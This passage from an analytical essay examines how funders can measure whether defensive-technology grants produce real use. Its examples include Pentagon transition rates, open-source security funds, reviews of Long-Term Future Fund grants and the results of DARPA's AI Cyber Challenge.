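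### How 90% becomes 27%

When a tool protects people through a chain of other organizations, some of the benefit is lost at each step. In a hypothetical example, a program writes 100 patches for flaws in open-source components of hospital equipment, and each flaw affects the same number of machines.

- Maintainers accept 90% of the patches, leaving 90.
- Equipment makers pass on 60% of those in updates to their own products, leaving 54.
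- Hospitals install the updates on half of the affected machines within six months, which is equivalent to fully installing 27 patches.

The team can truthfully report that maintainers accepted 90% of its patches, even though only 27% of the possible protection is in place. The calculation also shows that more money would help more with installing updates than with getting patches accepted. Protection would rise only to 30% if maintainers accepted every patch, but it would double to 54% if hospitals installed every update within six months.

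Even half in six months may be optimistic for hospitals. At a security conference, Jennifer Roberts of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, cited industry data showing that hospitals take an average of 491 days to deploy a patch after it becomes available, according to CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching as the industry knows* (2025). She repeated the figure that August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. CyberScoop also reported that Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, compared the hospital figure with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. ARPA-H attributes the delay to the number of connected devices, the limits of hospital IT departments, and the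 difficulty of taking equipment out of service to test and patch it.

If each unpatched machine had the same chance of receiving its update on any given day, an average wait of 491 days would mean that only about 31% had it after six months, and the 27% in the example would fall to 17%. But the average would also be 491 days if half of the machines took 60 days and the other half took 922, and then the original assumption of 50% in six months would be right. The average also depends on how the calculation treated machines that never got the patch, and neither report of Roberts's remarks names the study behind the number. An evaluator would do better to ask what share of machines had the patch after 30, 180 and 365 days.

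### What the Pentagon's innovation office counted

Government agencies call the move from research to use "transition". Because the government is often the customer for defence technology, its contracts can show whether it bought the result.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is a Pentagon office that pays companies to adapt commercial technology for military use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that DIU made 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. DIU counted a transition when a prototype led to a production award or contract. It reported 62 transitions and a transition rate of 51%.

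DIU's figure is 51%, although 62 is only 14% of 450, because DIU calculated it as a share of projects with at least one completed prototype, and a project can include several agreements. One project on secure space communications had nine. The 14% understates how often prototypes lead to purchases, because many of the 450 hadn't had enough time. The Navy, for instance, had two finished prototypes of a small undersea vehicle in 2019 but did not give one of them a production contract until 2023. It would be fairer to follow each year's agreements for the same length of time, say five years, and report what share had led to a purchase by then.

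Such delays also make annual totals hard to interpret. Defense Daily reported that DIU's transitions fell from 17 in fiscal 2022 to 10 in fiscal 2023, while it made a record number of prototype awards. Most of the 2023 awards could not have led to production that soon, so the fall is weak evidence about whether they were good choices.

A production award is better evidence of use than a successful demonstration, but it isn't a record of use. DIU put the combined ceiling of its production awards at more than $5.5 billion, which is the most the government may spend on them. Tools can also be in use before a production award. Officials told GAO that three of four prototypes for detecting interference with satellite navigation were already supplying data to military operations, although GAO mentions no production award in its summary of the project. A cybersecurity project did well by DIU's own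 measure, with three of its four prototypes for tracking malicious activity online leading to production awards from US Cyber Command by September 2024.

GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell whether these results were good enough. Three of its five performance goals lacked proper targets or deadlines. One of these was getting technology to the armed forces, for which DIU had set a target percentage in only some years. In 2023 DIU adopted a new aim of closing the military's most critical gaps, but by September 2024 it still had no measurable goals for that aim and so could not assess its progress.

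GAO made six recommendations. Three were that DIU set targets with dates, collect data on them and use the data in its decisions. The others concerned the goals of two offices within DIU and DIU's work with other defence innovation groups. DIU agreed with all six and said in May 2025 that it would include targets in its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO still listed all six as open after that update.

### What happened after the handover

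Moving a technology out of the laboratory does not guarantee that it will be used. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) examined 20 Pentagon programmes set up to make such transitions. Programmes that had figures reported that between 56% and 86% of their projects had transitioned. However, nearly a quarter of recent transitions were to test centres, companies or other research groups for further work. Most programmes stopped following a project when their funding for it ended, or soon afterwards.

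The Navy's Future Naval Capabilities programme reported a transition rate of 86%. A Navy board then checked 155 technologies that the programme had delivered between 2006 and 2011 to the offices that buy equipment. It found that 21% had reached the fleet, 44% had failed to, and 35% were still with the buying offices. Even if all of those had eventually reached the fleet, the total would have been 56%. The 86% and the 21% may cover different years, but delivery to a buyer often did not lead to use.

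GAO urged the Pentagon to make every programme do this kind of follow-up. The Pentagon replied that this would take a lot of time and labour, and GAO suggested following a subset of projects instead. That would suit most foundations too, since they would probably learn more from 20 carefully checked projects than from 200 self-reports.

A programme with a strict definition of success can look worse than one with a loose definition. The table shows what some of these success rates counted. It includes 44 projects from the Rapid Innovation Program, which pays mainly small businesses to finish promising technology. The projects come from GAO's audit, *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015). Nextgov's *Many Projects in Pentagon's Emerging Tech Program Still Stuck in Development* (2015) reports the audit's results.

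| Programme | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Future Naval Capabilities | Passing the technology on, usually to a buying office | 86% |
| Future Naval Capabilities, after follow-up | Deployment in the fleet | 21% |
| Army Manufacturing Technology | Passing the technology on | 79% |
| Navy Manufacturing Technology | A manufacturer putting the technology into effect | 57% |
| Rapid Innovation Program | Reaching a buying office, military user, main contractor or the market | 50% |
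| Defense Innovation Unit | A production award, among projects with a finished prototype | 51% |

The Army's manufacturing programme may not have done better than the Navy's, because the Navy counted only projects that manufacturers implemented.

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) looked at 150 programmes that DARPA had completed between 2010 and 2014, but could not reliably report how many had transitioned because definitions of transition were inconsistent. According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), DARPA counted a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships as a transition because it had gone on to further development, while GAO counted it as a failure because the funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition to settle the disagreement. GAO had also asked it to adopt a common definition for its small-business research awards, but the Pentagon only partly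 agreed, citing the difficulty of getting better data.

In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security started Transition to Practice, a programme that took cybersecurity tools from federally funded laboratories and universities, helped to test them, and introduced them to companies and investors. Its published results were mostly licences. *DOE-Backed National Labs License 19 Cybersecurity Tools to Private Sector* (Crews, 2018) reported 19 licensed tools by March 2018. Intelligence Community News' *DHS S&T transitions 20th cybersecurity technology through TTP* reported that two months later the department announced its 20th commercialized technology, a network sensor that a California company had licensed. iHLS's *Homeland Security Technologies on Their Way to Market* gave a different breakdown, with 8 tools licensed, 15 in pilots and 5 released as open source.

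A company with a licence to build a product may never finish it. In GovCIO Media's *DHS 'Transition to Practice' Program Expands from Cybersecurity*, the programme's manager said that a handful of start-ups had come out of the programme, and that a couple of them had products on the market, had venture capital or were in talks to raise it. DHS expanded the programme beyond cybersecurity because of this record. None of these accounts includes the number of organizations that used the tools, so they don't show whether the programme protected many networks or few.

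### Tracing a grant to a purchase

In principle, an outsider could look for the connection in public spending records instead of the agencies' own reports. Bresler and Bresler (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of DoD-Funded Assistance Projects on the Availability of New Warfighting Capabilities*, tried this for the Defense Department's grants and similar awards, known as assistance. They downloaded the unclassified records for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, which covered about $51.8 billion. From the 90 programmes, they selected 22 that dealt with research and development. These had paid out $31.3 billion, and the records included 26,569 research awards.

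The Breslers wanted to find out how often grant-funded research led to something the military later bought. They could not, because purchase records have no field showing whether a product began with an earlier grant. They therefore report no transition rate, and their study is not evidence that the rate was low.

The award records, though numerous, also contained limited information. The whole description was "NEW COOPERATIVE AGREEMENT" in 89 cases, and hundreds more contained little beyond "GRANT". Much of the money went to universities and other intermediaries that passed it on. The largest research award, worth more than $1.4 billion, went to a manufacturing consortium that distributed about 84% of it through 530 smaller awards. The main analysis did not include such sub-awards. The Breslers also acknowledge that their choice of 22 programmes was subjective.

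If records don't link a grant to later use of the tool, an evaluator could look for indirect evidence. They could review every later contract the grant recipient won and judge whether the product resembled the funded research, or search contracts for mentions of the recipient's patents. They could also count how often later proposals cite the research, or read final reports for signs of how mature the technology was. All of these methods would take a lot of work, and each has a weakness. For example, a large university or company may have hundreds of contracts unrelated to the grant, and a mature technology may still have no users.

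A simpler solution for future grants would be for officials to include the grant's identifying number, which every federal award already has, in any later contract for the resulting product. They would sometimes omit it or not know it, but even an incomplete record would be an improvement. The number might also help buyers find the research. The Breslers spoke to dozens of people in the defence community and concluded that assistance programmes did not formally tell the armed services what their projects had produced.

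### When users leave no record

Free software leaves no purchase record to trace, and people can change and share a program under an open-source licence without telling its developers. A company can build the program into its own product, and the hospitals that buy the product may not know it contains the program.

A tool's makers could have each copy report back to them, but many security-conscious users object to software that sends information to strangers, and some machines have no internet connection. Users can also remove the reporting from the code. For some tools, a list of users would be dangerous. For example, governments that install spyware on journalists' phones would want to know who runs a program that detects it.

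Evaluators can get some of the information without identifying anyone. Debian, a free operating system, invites users to submit regular, anonymous reports of which programs they have installed and which they use. The people who agree may not be typical, but changes over time can still show whether a tool is gaining or losing users. A program that checks for updates once a week gives its makers a rough count of active copies, even if they store no addresses. Researchers can also scan servers on the public internet to see which version of a program each one is running, but they can't reach machines inside a hospital's private network this way.

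Other evidence is already public. Developers who use a security tool in an open-source project often leave its settings file in the code, where an evaluator can search for it. Maintainers sometimes name the tool that found a flaw when they publish the fix. Some companies supply a list of the components in their software, which can help evaluators trace a patch from an open-source project to the products that contain it.

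Where a complete list of possible users exists, it may be best to ask a random sample of them. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals said they used the program, the 95% confidence interval for all hospitals would run from about 21% to 39%, which is precise enough for most funding decisions. The main danger is that many hospitals won't reply. If only 50 of the 100 answered and 15 of those used the program, the true figure for the sample could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, so it would be worth paying somebody to telephone the rest.

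## What have reviews of past grants found?

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of 23 grants, using little more than a search engine. The grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations and spends them on improving humanity's long-term prospects, often by reducing risks from AI. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

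### Twenty-three grants and a search engine

The fund had made the grants in November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had already had about two years to produce something. Sempere briefly searched for each project on Google and two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged it by what turned up. Sempere aimed to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time.

| How the project turned out | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
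|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | | $803,650 | |

The table leaves out five more grants, worth $195,000, because Sempere saw a possible conflict of interest.

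The success rate depends heavily on how the six grants with very little information turned out. If all six failed, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, rising to 17 (74%) if all six succeeded. Sempere refers to "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than either figure, and does not explain the calculation. If all six failed, the successful grants would account for 41% of the money. Also counting the five omitted grants as failures would give a success rate of 11 in 28, or 39%.

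Even 48% may be too low, because some grantees with no online presence had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere learned this by following up some of these grantees, after at first suspecting that they had achieved nothing.

Each project's category also depends on how its results compared with expectations. An ambitious project that achieved half its aims could therefore rank below a modest one that did everything it promised, even if the ambitious one did more good.

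Few of the grants were for defensive tools, so neither figure measures how often defensive technology grants succeed. Sempere published only two of the individual assessments. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant and 107,000 over the next two years, so Sempere judged the grant more successful than expected. In the results chain, this is evidence of adoption, but Sempere did not know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor. The other assessment, of a community centre in Moscow, relied largely on the organizer's own account.

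### Asking the people involved

Reviews of cybersecurity grants are closer to the subject, but most depend on what grantees and staff say. The Digital Defenders Partnership gives emergency grants, training and longer-term help to human rights defenders who face hacking, surveillance and other digital threats. Seven governments fund it, and provided about €3.5 million a year between 2020 and 2022. The partnership commissioned an outside evaluation, Ferro, Gsenger and Wagner's *External Mid-Term Evaluation of Digital Defenders Partnership* (2022), which draws on documents, two workshops and 42 interviews.

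Only five of the 42 interviewees were independent experts. The others worked for the programme, funded it, benefited from it or belonged to its network. A programme staff member also gave the evaluators the list from which they picked the first 14 interviewees, and advised them on which countries to study.

All the beneficiaries felt that the support had helped them, and organizations reported that they could cope better with digital threats. This is evidence of adoption and of a perceived protective effect. The published version of the evaluation doesn't compare the number of successful attacks before and after the support, or recipients with groups that the programme turned away. The second comparison might have been feasible, because the partnership gets many more requests than it can fund.

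Ferro and colleagues found that the partnership's monitoring could not show whether its longer-term grants did more good than paying a local specialist to work with organizations directly. The grants cost €30,000 to €40,000 on average, about as much as the specialist would. They advised the partnership to monitor effects more and activities less. They also warned that it mostly reached people through its existing contacts, so it may have been missing defenders who had no links to the digital security world. That would limit how many of the people most in need it reached, however much the support helped those who got it.

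The Ford Foundation published an account of its five-year Grantee Safety Program by the person who managed it. The programme's 70-question online security assessment had received about 3,500 visits a month since 2020. More than 300 grantees had taken part in a four-month course, and 88% of the 2023 participants said it had left their organization in a stronger place. But the number of visits doesn't measure how many people completed the assessment or followed its advice. As in the Fast Grants survey, the people who judged the benefit had received it for free and hoped to keep the funder's support.

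Ford could have got better evidence by asking organizations to complete its questionnaire before the course and again a year later. The answers would still be self-reports, but it is harder to exaggerate about whether every employee uses two-step login than about whether the organization is "stronger".

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays developers to maintain open-source software that many other products depend on, under contracts worth at least €50,000. Its *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) also relies on interviews, which covered six of the first nine projects. Participation was voluntary, and people outside the programme team conducted the interviews. The report appeared in April 2023, a month before the contracts were due to end, and was meant mainly to test the fund's procedures.

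According to the interviews, most project teams used the money to speed up urgent work that they would otherwise have had to fit around paid jobs for other clients. One participant thought the team might have done the work anyway, but more slowly and less ambitiously. If so, the fund can be credited only with the time saved and the extra quality on that project.

The projects generally could not count their users, as is usual with free software, but the fund estimated that 7 to 8 billion copies of curl, a tool for transferring data, were in use in smartphones alone. Everyone agrees that software like this is very widely used, so an evaluator mainly needs to know whether the funded work made it safer than it would otherwise have been.

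### Comparing funded and unfunded software

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) came closer to an answer by comparing four of the German fund's early projects with similar software it had not funded. The four projects were curl, the Fortran programming language, and the services that distribute add-on packages for the Python and Ruby languages. Domenech Burin is a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, which now runs the fund.

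The study used a method called generalized synthetic control. It estimates how active each funded project would have been without the money, based on the project's own past and on the activity of unfunded projects over the same period. Suppose curl's activity had for years closely followed a certain mix of unfunded projects. If that mix implies 80 code changes in a later month and curl makes 100, the method credits the funding with the other 20. (These numbers are invented.)

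| Measure of activity | Effect of funding |
|---|---|
| Changes to the code | Increase |
| Changes proposed and changes accepted | Increase |
| New bug reports and requests | Increase |
| New versions released | No significant effect |
| Number of contributors | No significant effect |
| Bug reports and requests closed | No significant effect |

Domenech Burin concludes that the money got more work out of the existing developers but did not attract new ones or clear the backlog faster. This evidence of additionality comes from a comparison, unlike the evidence from the interviews. However, it concerns outputs, and their implications for security are unclear. More bug reports could mean that the software had more faults or that more people were looking for them. Users normally receive changes through new versions, and the number of versions didn't clearly rise, although each one may have contained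 more improvements.

The four contracts also had different purposes. For instance, the one for curl covered 122 known bugs, while the one for Fortran paid for modernization. An average across all four may be a poor measure of whether each project did what the fund paid for.

*Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), by the same author, explains why stronger evidence is hard to get. The agency uses expert knowledge to choose projects, so it is unlikely to select them at random. Many projects have several funders at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. A rise in published vulnerabilities can be good news, because it may mean that developers are finding and disclosing existing flaws. The fund has spent €39 million on more than 110 projects, so results for four of them can't establish how well it works overall.

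Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding*, favour combining numbers like these with interviews. *How OSPOs can measure the impact of OSS funding* (2026), a guide for open-source program offices by one of the toolkit's authors, notes that money can cause tension within a project. An interviewer might hear about a quarrel over who gets paid, but a count of code changes would not show it until somebody left.

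### Assessing the funder instead of the grants

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, evaluates funds to decide which to recommend. In 2023 it assessed the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which the adviser Longview Philanthropy runs to reduce global catastrophic risks. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organization it assessed, including planning and internal discussion.

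Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, mostly judged how Longview made its decisions. He had partial or full access to the reasoning behind six of its past grants and investigations, as well as some material on the fund's own grants. He looked for signs that Longview had consulted experts, considered what other funders would do and taken the case against each grant seriously, and he generally found them.

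Townsend describes one check against results, for an older Longview grant made outside the fund. The grantee had performed at or above Longview's forecasts. However, Longview did not make forecasts for every grant, and it told Townsend that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. This leaves out the grants it doesn't renew, which are probably less successful, so its forecasts will tend to look better than they are.

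There was also a conflict of interest, which Townsend discloses at the start. Giving What We Can had come up with the fund, asked Longview to run it, and written its publicity.

In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but said it should answer applicants faster and keep better records of its reasons. Giving What We Can found no clear reason to prefer either this fund or the other fund it evaluated, so it recommended both and planned to split its own money equally between them. An equal split is sensible when nobody can tell which fund does more good, but it isn't evidence that the two are equally effective. As of *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can had not re-evaluated either fund, though both were among its next priorities.

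### Going back years later

Some of the best evidence of lasting use comes from ARDC, a foundation that supports amateur radio and digital communications. Amateur radio can be a defensive technology because it lets people pass messages when a disaster knocks out the phone network. For ARDC's *Grants Evaluation Team Findings* (2026), 11 volunteers, including former applicants, reviewed 49 final reports. They rated 79% of the projects successful and a good use of funds, compared with 84% the year before, according to ARDC's *Findings from the 2026 Grants Evaluation Team (GET)* (2026). They rated no project a complete failure.

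The volunteers mostly read grantees' own accounts, and they acknowledge that they see outputs better than outcomes. For example, they can count how many people got a radio licence, but not how many used it.

ARDC has become much better at finding out what happened to its projects. In 2024, its reviewers could not tell how 22% of projects had turned out, close to the 26% on which Sempere found very little. The share fell to 9% in 2025 and was 10% in 2026. ARDC gives some of the credit to new procedures for getting results from research grantees. Funders may therefore be able to avoid much of the uncertainty about old grants by asking for the right information while grantees are still responsive.

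In 2025, ARDC also surveyed 53 emergency communications projects that had ended at least a year earlier, and got 24 replies. Nineteen groups used the equipment at least twice a year, eight of them every week. Two more used it "regularly" or "numerous times". One had stopped because the equipment no longer worked with the local emergency services' systems, and the other two could not answer. Nine groups had used the equipment in real emergencies, such as fires, floods and hurricanes.

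Nine of the 24 projects that replied (38%) had used their equipment in an emergency, but 29 did not reply. If none of those 29 had used theirs, the share for all 53 would be 17%, and if all of them had, 72%. ARDC says that at least 43% of the grants (23 of 53) still have an effect. That seems to include the two groups that could not answer, and without them the minimum is 40%. Either figure is good evidence of lasting adoption for such a cheap survey. The survey did not cover how many people the radios helped, or whether those people could have got help some other way.

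The volunteers also searched for traces of 12 old research projects and found a paper, an active website or some other useful remnant for about two thirds of them. Many links were dead, so ARDC now saves its own copies of results.

### What funders publish

Evaluators seldom find the answers they need in annual reports, because funders write them partly to attract donors. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* describes a programme that received $10.8 million in 2025 and supported 15 grantees, most of which worked on diplomacy and policy rather than tools. One $250,000 grant went towards a new dialogue between the United States, Russia and China on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. The report explains why such talks might help, but holding them is an output, and the report gives no evidence that the risk of war fell.

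Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) includes more evidence of adoption. Hemex Health, which makes tests for sickle cell disease, has sold roughly 3 million tests, and more than 3,300 of its readers are in use across 40 countries. The Sentinel project, which develops technology for detecting viral outbreaks early in West Africa, has contributed to the responses to Covid-19, mpox and Ebola. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples because they went well, so they can't show how often its grants succeed. The list also covers its global health and wellbeing work, not its biosecurity fund.

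The next table compares the public evidence on six programmes active since 2023. Where an entry is "None found", the funder may still have private evidence.

| Programme | Grants | Outputs | Adoption | Outside review | Measured change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Names projects | Four projects compared with unfunded ones | Rough estimates for a few tools | Of its planning | None found |
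| ARDC | Describes them online | Yearly review by volunteers | Survey on emergency radio | None found | None found |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Lists them, some with reasons | Sempere's searches | A few cases | Sempere; Giving What We Can | None found |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Publishes grant reports | None found | None found | Giving What We Can | None found |
| Ford's Grantee Safety Program | Gives types and some totals | Course attendance | Visits to its questionnaire | None found | None found |
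| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risk programme | Names examples, some with amounts | Talks and research begun | None found | None found | None found |

The outside review of the Sovereign Tech Agency was part of a report on German digital policy by the research organizations ZEW and Agora Digital. Domenech Burin writes that they gave the agency 3.8 out of 5 for directing its policy towards results, and identified a lack of quantitative assessment and limited access to data as the main weaknesses.

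It would be unfair to ask the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme for adoption figures yet, because the foundation was still finalizing its grants when Zaremba described the programme. Balvi has had longer to produce results, since its money dates from 2021. The grantees that have built successful businesses must know how many devices they have sold, and publishing the total would be a good start.

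### Is review worth the cost?

A later post on the EA Forum called for a thorough evaluation of seven years of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds. One example was a $100,000 grant, made in July 2022, for a video game about how to design an AI that will let people switch it off. Nearly two years later, the author could find no sign of the game.

The fund manager who assessed the application replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but that most early-stage ventures produce nothing. Donors should not expect analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health, because no such analysis exists for projects meant to help the long-term future.

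The reply is right about the end of the results chain, because researchers can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but nobody can compare two versions of the next century. The start of the chain is much easier to check. A funder can find out in a few minutes whether a developer has released a game, and it can make a similar check for every grant, however speculative the final benefit.

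One commenter suggested that funders spend 2% of their grant money on outside evaluation. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to review three years of grants. The review would pay for itself if it made the remaining grants just over 2% more effective. I think that is a low bar if the funder is willing to change its decisions based on the findings, but otherwise the review would waste the money.

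The right amount of review also depends on the size of the grant. If an evaluator charges $500 a day, two days' work would cost 10% of a $10,000 grant but only 0.5% of a $200,000 one. It makes sense to check all the small grants quickly and study the large ones in depth.

Evaluation also creates work for grantees. Staff at the Digital Defenders Partnership told Ferro and colleagues that measuring performance felt like ticking boxes for donors and was a heavy burden on grantees. A participant in the Sovereign Tech Fund's pilot called time sheets "definitely a pain". The fund now keeps progress reports short and accepts links to the code in place of written updates, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site on digital public services. Domenech Burin's comparison used activity data that were already public, so it required hardly any extra work from developers. But a manager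 at the Long-Term Future Fund said that agreeing on targets and tying payments to them could easily double the time needed to assess an application.

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken one could do a grantee disproportionate harm, and partly because most grantees had taken reasonable risks in good faith. These are good reasons not to publish a list of failures by name after a quick search. A funder can still publish totals, as Sempere did, or individual results with the grantee's permission. At least one grantee from 2019 offered to have their result made public.

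Human rights work carries a more serious danger, because a detailed report could help a government identify the people a programme protects. An evaluator with private access can still check the results and publish only general findings.

### Would a funder notice a large success?

Many funders of speculative work practise hits-based giving: they accept many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, so a low success rate may be a good sign. Sempere found the 30 to 40% success rate disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead wondered whether such good results meant the fund was being too cautious.

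We can't settle this from the table of outcomes, because it doesn't show how much good each project did. As another reader pointed out, a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit, even one that did worse than hoped.

The size of each success matters as well as the number of successes. For example, two funders might each make 20 grants of $50,000. The cautious funder has 15 successes that each prevent $100,000 of losses, for a total of $1.5 million. The bold funder has one success, which prevents $10 million of losses. The bold funder has done far more good, even though its success rate is 5% and the cautious funder's is 75%.

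A funder with 19 failures and one great success looks much like a funder with 20 failures until somebody examines the grants. An evaluator who picks 5 of the first funder's 20 grants at random has a 75% chance of missing the success. It would be better to check all 20 briefly, then study in depth the most promising few and a couple of randomly chosen apparent failures, in case the quick check missed something.

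Funders may miss a defensive tool's huge success if they don't look for it, because that success consists of attacks and infections that never happen. A patch to a widely used program might prevent a disaster without anyone, including its author, ever finding out. Funders may think they don't need to look because a huge success is often obvious for a company whose product sells in the millions, but this is less true of defensive tools.

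People can disagree about what a project achieved even when it is clearly popular. During the argument over the missing video game, commenters discussed an earlier game about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. That game drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. The fund manager knew several people who had learned about safety ideas from it and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Neither had good data, and the manager suggested that a question in a survey of people in the field could help settle the disagreement.

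A funder may also deserve little credit for an obvious success. The most promising projects tend to attract several funders, and Townsend notes that many Emerging Challenges Fund grants go to projects that somebody else would have paid for. If the bold funder's one success had a 90% chance of getting the money elsewhere, the expected value of its grant falls from $10 million to $1 million, ignoring any good the other funders did with the money they saved. That is less than the cautious funder achieved, assuming nobody else would have paid for the cautious funder's projects. A hits-based funder therefore has more reason than most to investigate what would have happened without its grant, since its whole record may depend on whether one or two projects needed its money.

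Funders can also check whether they are getting as many great successes as they expected. Suppose a funder believes that one grant in ten will be a great success. If it is right, there is still a 12% chance of none in the first 20 grants, so a poor start could easily be bad luck. The chance of none in 50 grants is only about 0.5%, and a funder with no great successes by then should conclude that its estimate was too optimistic. The test works only if the funder decides beforehand what would count as a great success and which grants are long shots. Otherwise it can call any failure a long shot and any pleasant surprise a great success.

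## What became of the tools built for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is better documented than most grants because the organizers scored every entry and the winners had to publish their code. DARPA ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the health research agency. Each team built a cyber reasoning system, software that finds vulnerabilities, confirms them and writes patches without human help. The organizers wanted tools to protect the open-source code that hospitals, water plants and power companies depend on.

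### The prizes and their conditions

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024. The best seven received $2 million each and spent a year improving their systems. The top three in the final, in August 2025, won a further $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA (2024) puts the total prize money at $29.5 million, while Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts it at $30.5 million. ARPA-H committed $20 million towards the prizes and getting the technology into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their AI models.

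Any team that accepted prize money had to release its system as open source, according to *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Linux Foundation's Open Source Security Foundation. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, adds that the finalists would get help turning their systems into products.

### Fifty-four flaws out of 63

For the final, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA. Many news reports have lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total. For example, Sabin (2025) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that the systems found 77% and patched 61%. One passage on DARPA's page still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but that share would be 80% (43 of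 54).

No single system matched these totals. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported that its system, Buttercup, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. Anyone who installs only Buttercup should expect results closer to those than to the totals.

Breakdowns explain much of the difference between the teams' scores. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code, scores and logs of all seven finalists. The researchers had unusually good access because some of them had competed and others had helped to organize the contest. They found that the winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits mainly because its system kept running for the whole 143 hours. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, and the third-placed system, from Theori, made little progress after the early phases. The likely cause was a single program, the network analyser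 Wireshark, whose test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which system is best at finding difficult flaws, although a hospital would also care about reliability.

DARPA also points to the improvement since the semifinal, when the teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. But the tasks differed between the two rounds, and the commercial AI models the systems used improved in the year between them.

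A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler patching tools on the same 63 flaws and had experts review the patches. Of those that passed the tests, 38% from one tool and 46% from the other were wrong. One wrong patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave some pixels the wrong colours. The two best teams did better, and about 16% and 21% of their patches failed. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that a separate review of 630 AI-written patches found 20% to 40% of them wrong.

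### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the average competition task had cost about $152. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a set of slides by the contest's manager, Carney, defines this as the cost of one successful submission, which could be a patch, an input that proved a flaw existed, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle of related findings. DARPA compared the figure with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay to people who report flaws. The comparison is misleading because a successful submission did not necessarily repair a flaw.

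The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. The cost per flaw would probably be lower for one system working alone, because several teams often paid to fix the same flaw and the total also covered the search for real flaws.

Neither figure includes the cost of having people check the patches. When Zhang and colleagues gave all 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running the model cost about $120, but checking the patches took a person-week of expert time. The figures also leave out the $14 million that the finalists received to develop their systems. A funder deciding whether to hold another contest has to count that money, though a hospital deciding whether to run a finished tool can ignore it.

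### Twenty-seven real issues

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the final, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Woeste refers to 27 candidate issues.

Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which OpenSSF brought in to deal with these findings. OSTIF chose a firm called Ada Logics to test each one before anybody contacted the software's maintainers, and its engineers reproduced all 27. This shows that the faults were real, but several were not new security problems:

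- Some fell outside what the project regards as a security risk. Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warns its users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so a file that merely causes an error does not count.
- Maintainers had already fixed some of them by the time the engineers reproduced them.
- OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, had already found one, which the project had not yet fixed.

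Woeste does not give the number in each group, so 27 is an upper limit on the new vulnerabilities.

The contest probably deserves some credit for flaws that maintainers had already fixed, though an evaluator would normally give it none. The teams had sent some projects new test programs, and Woeste thinks it likely that these uncovered the same bugs before Ada Logics had finished its checks. If so, the contest led to those fixes.

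### Why outsiders could not run the systems

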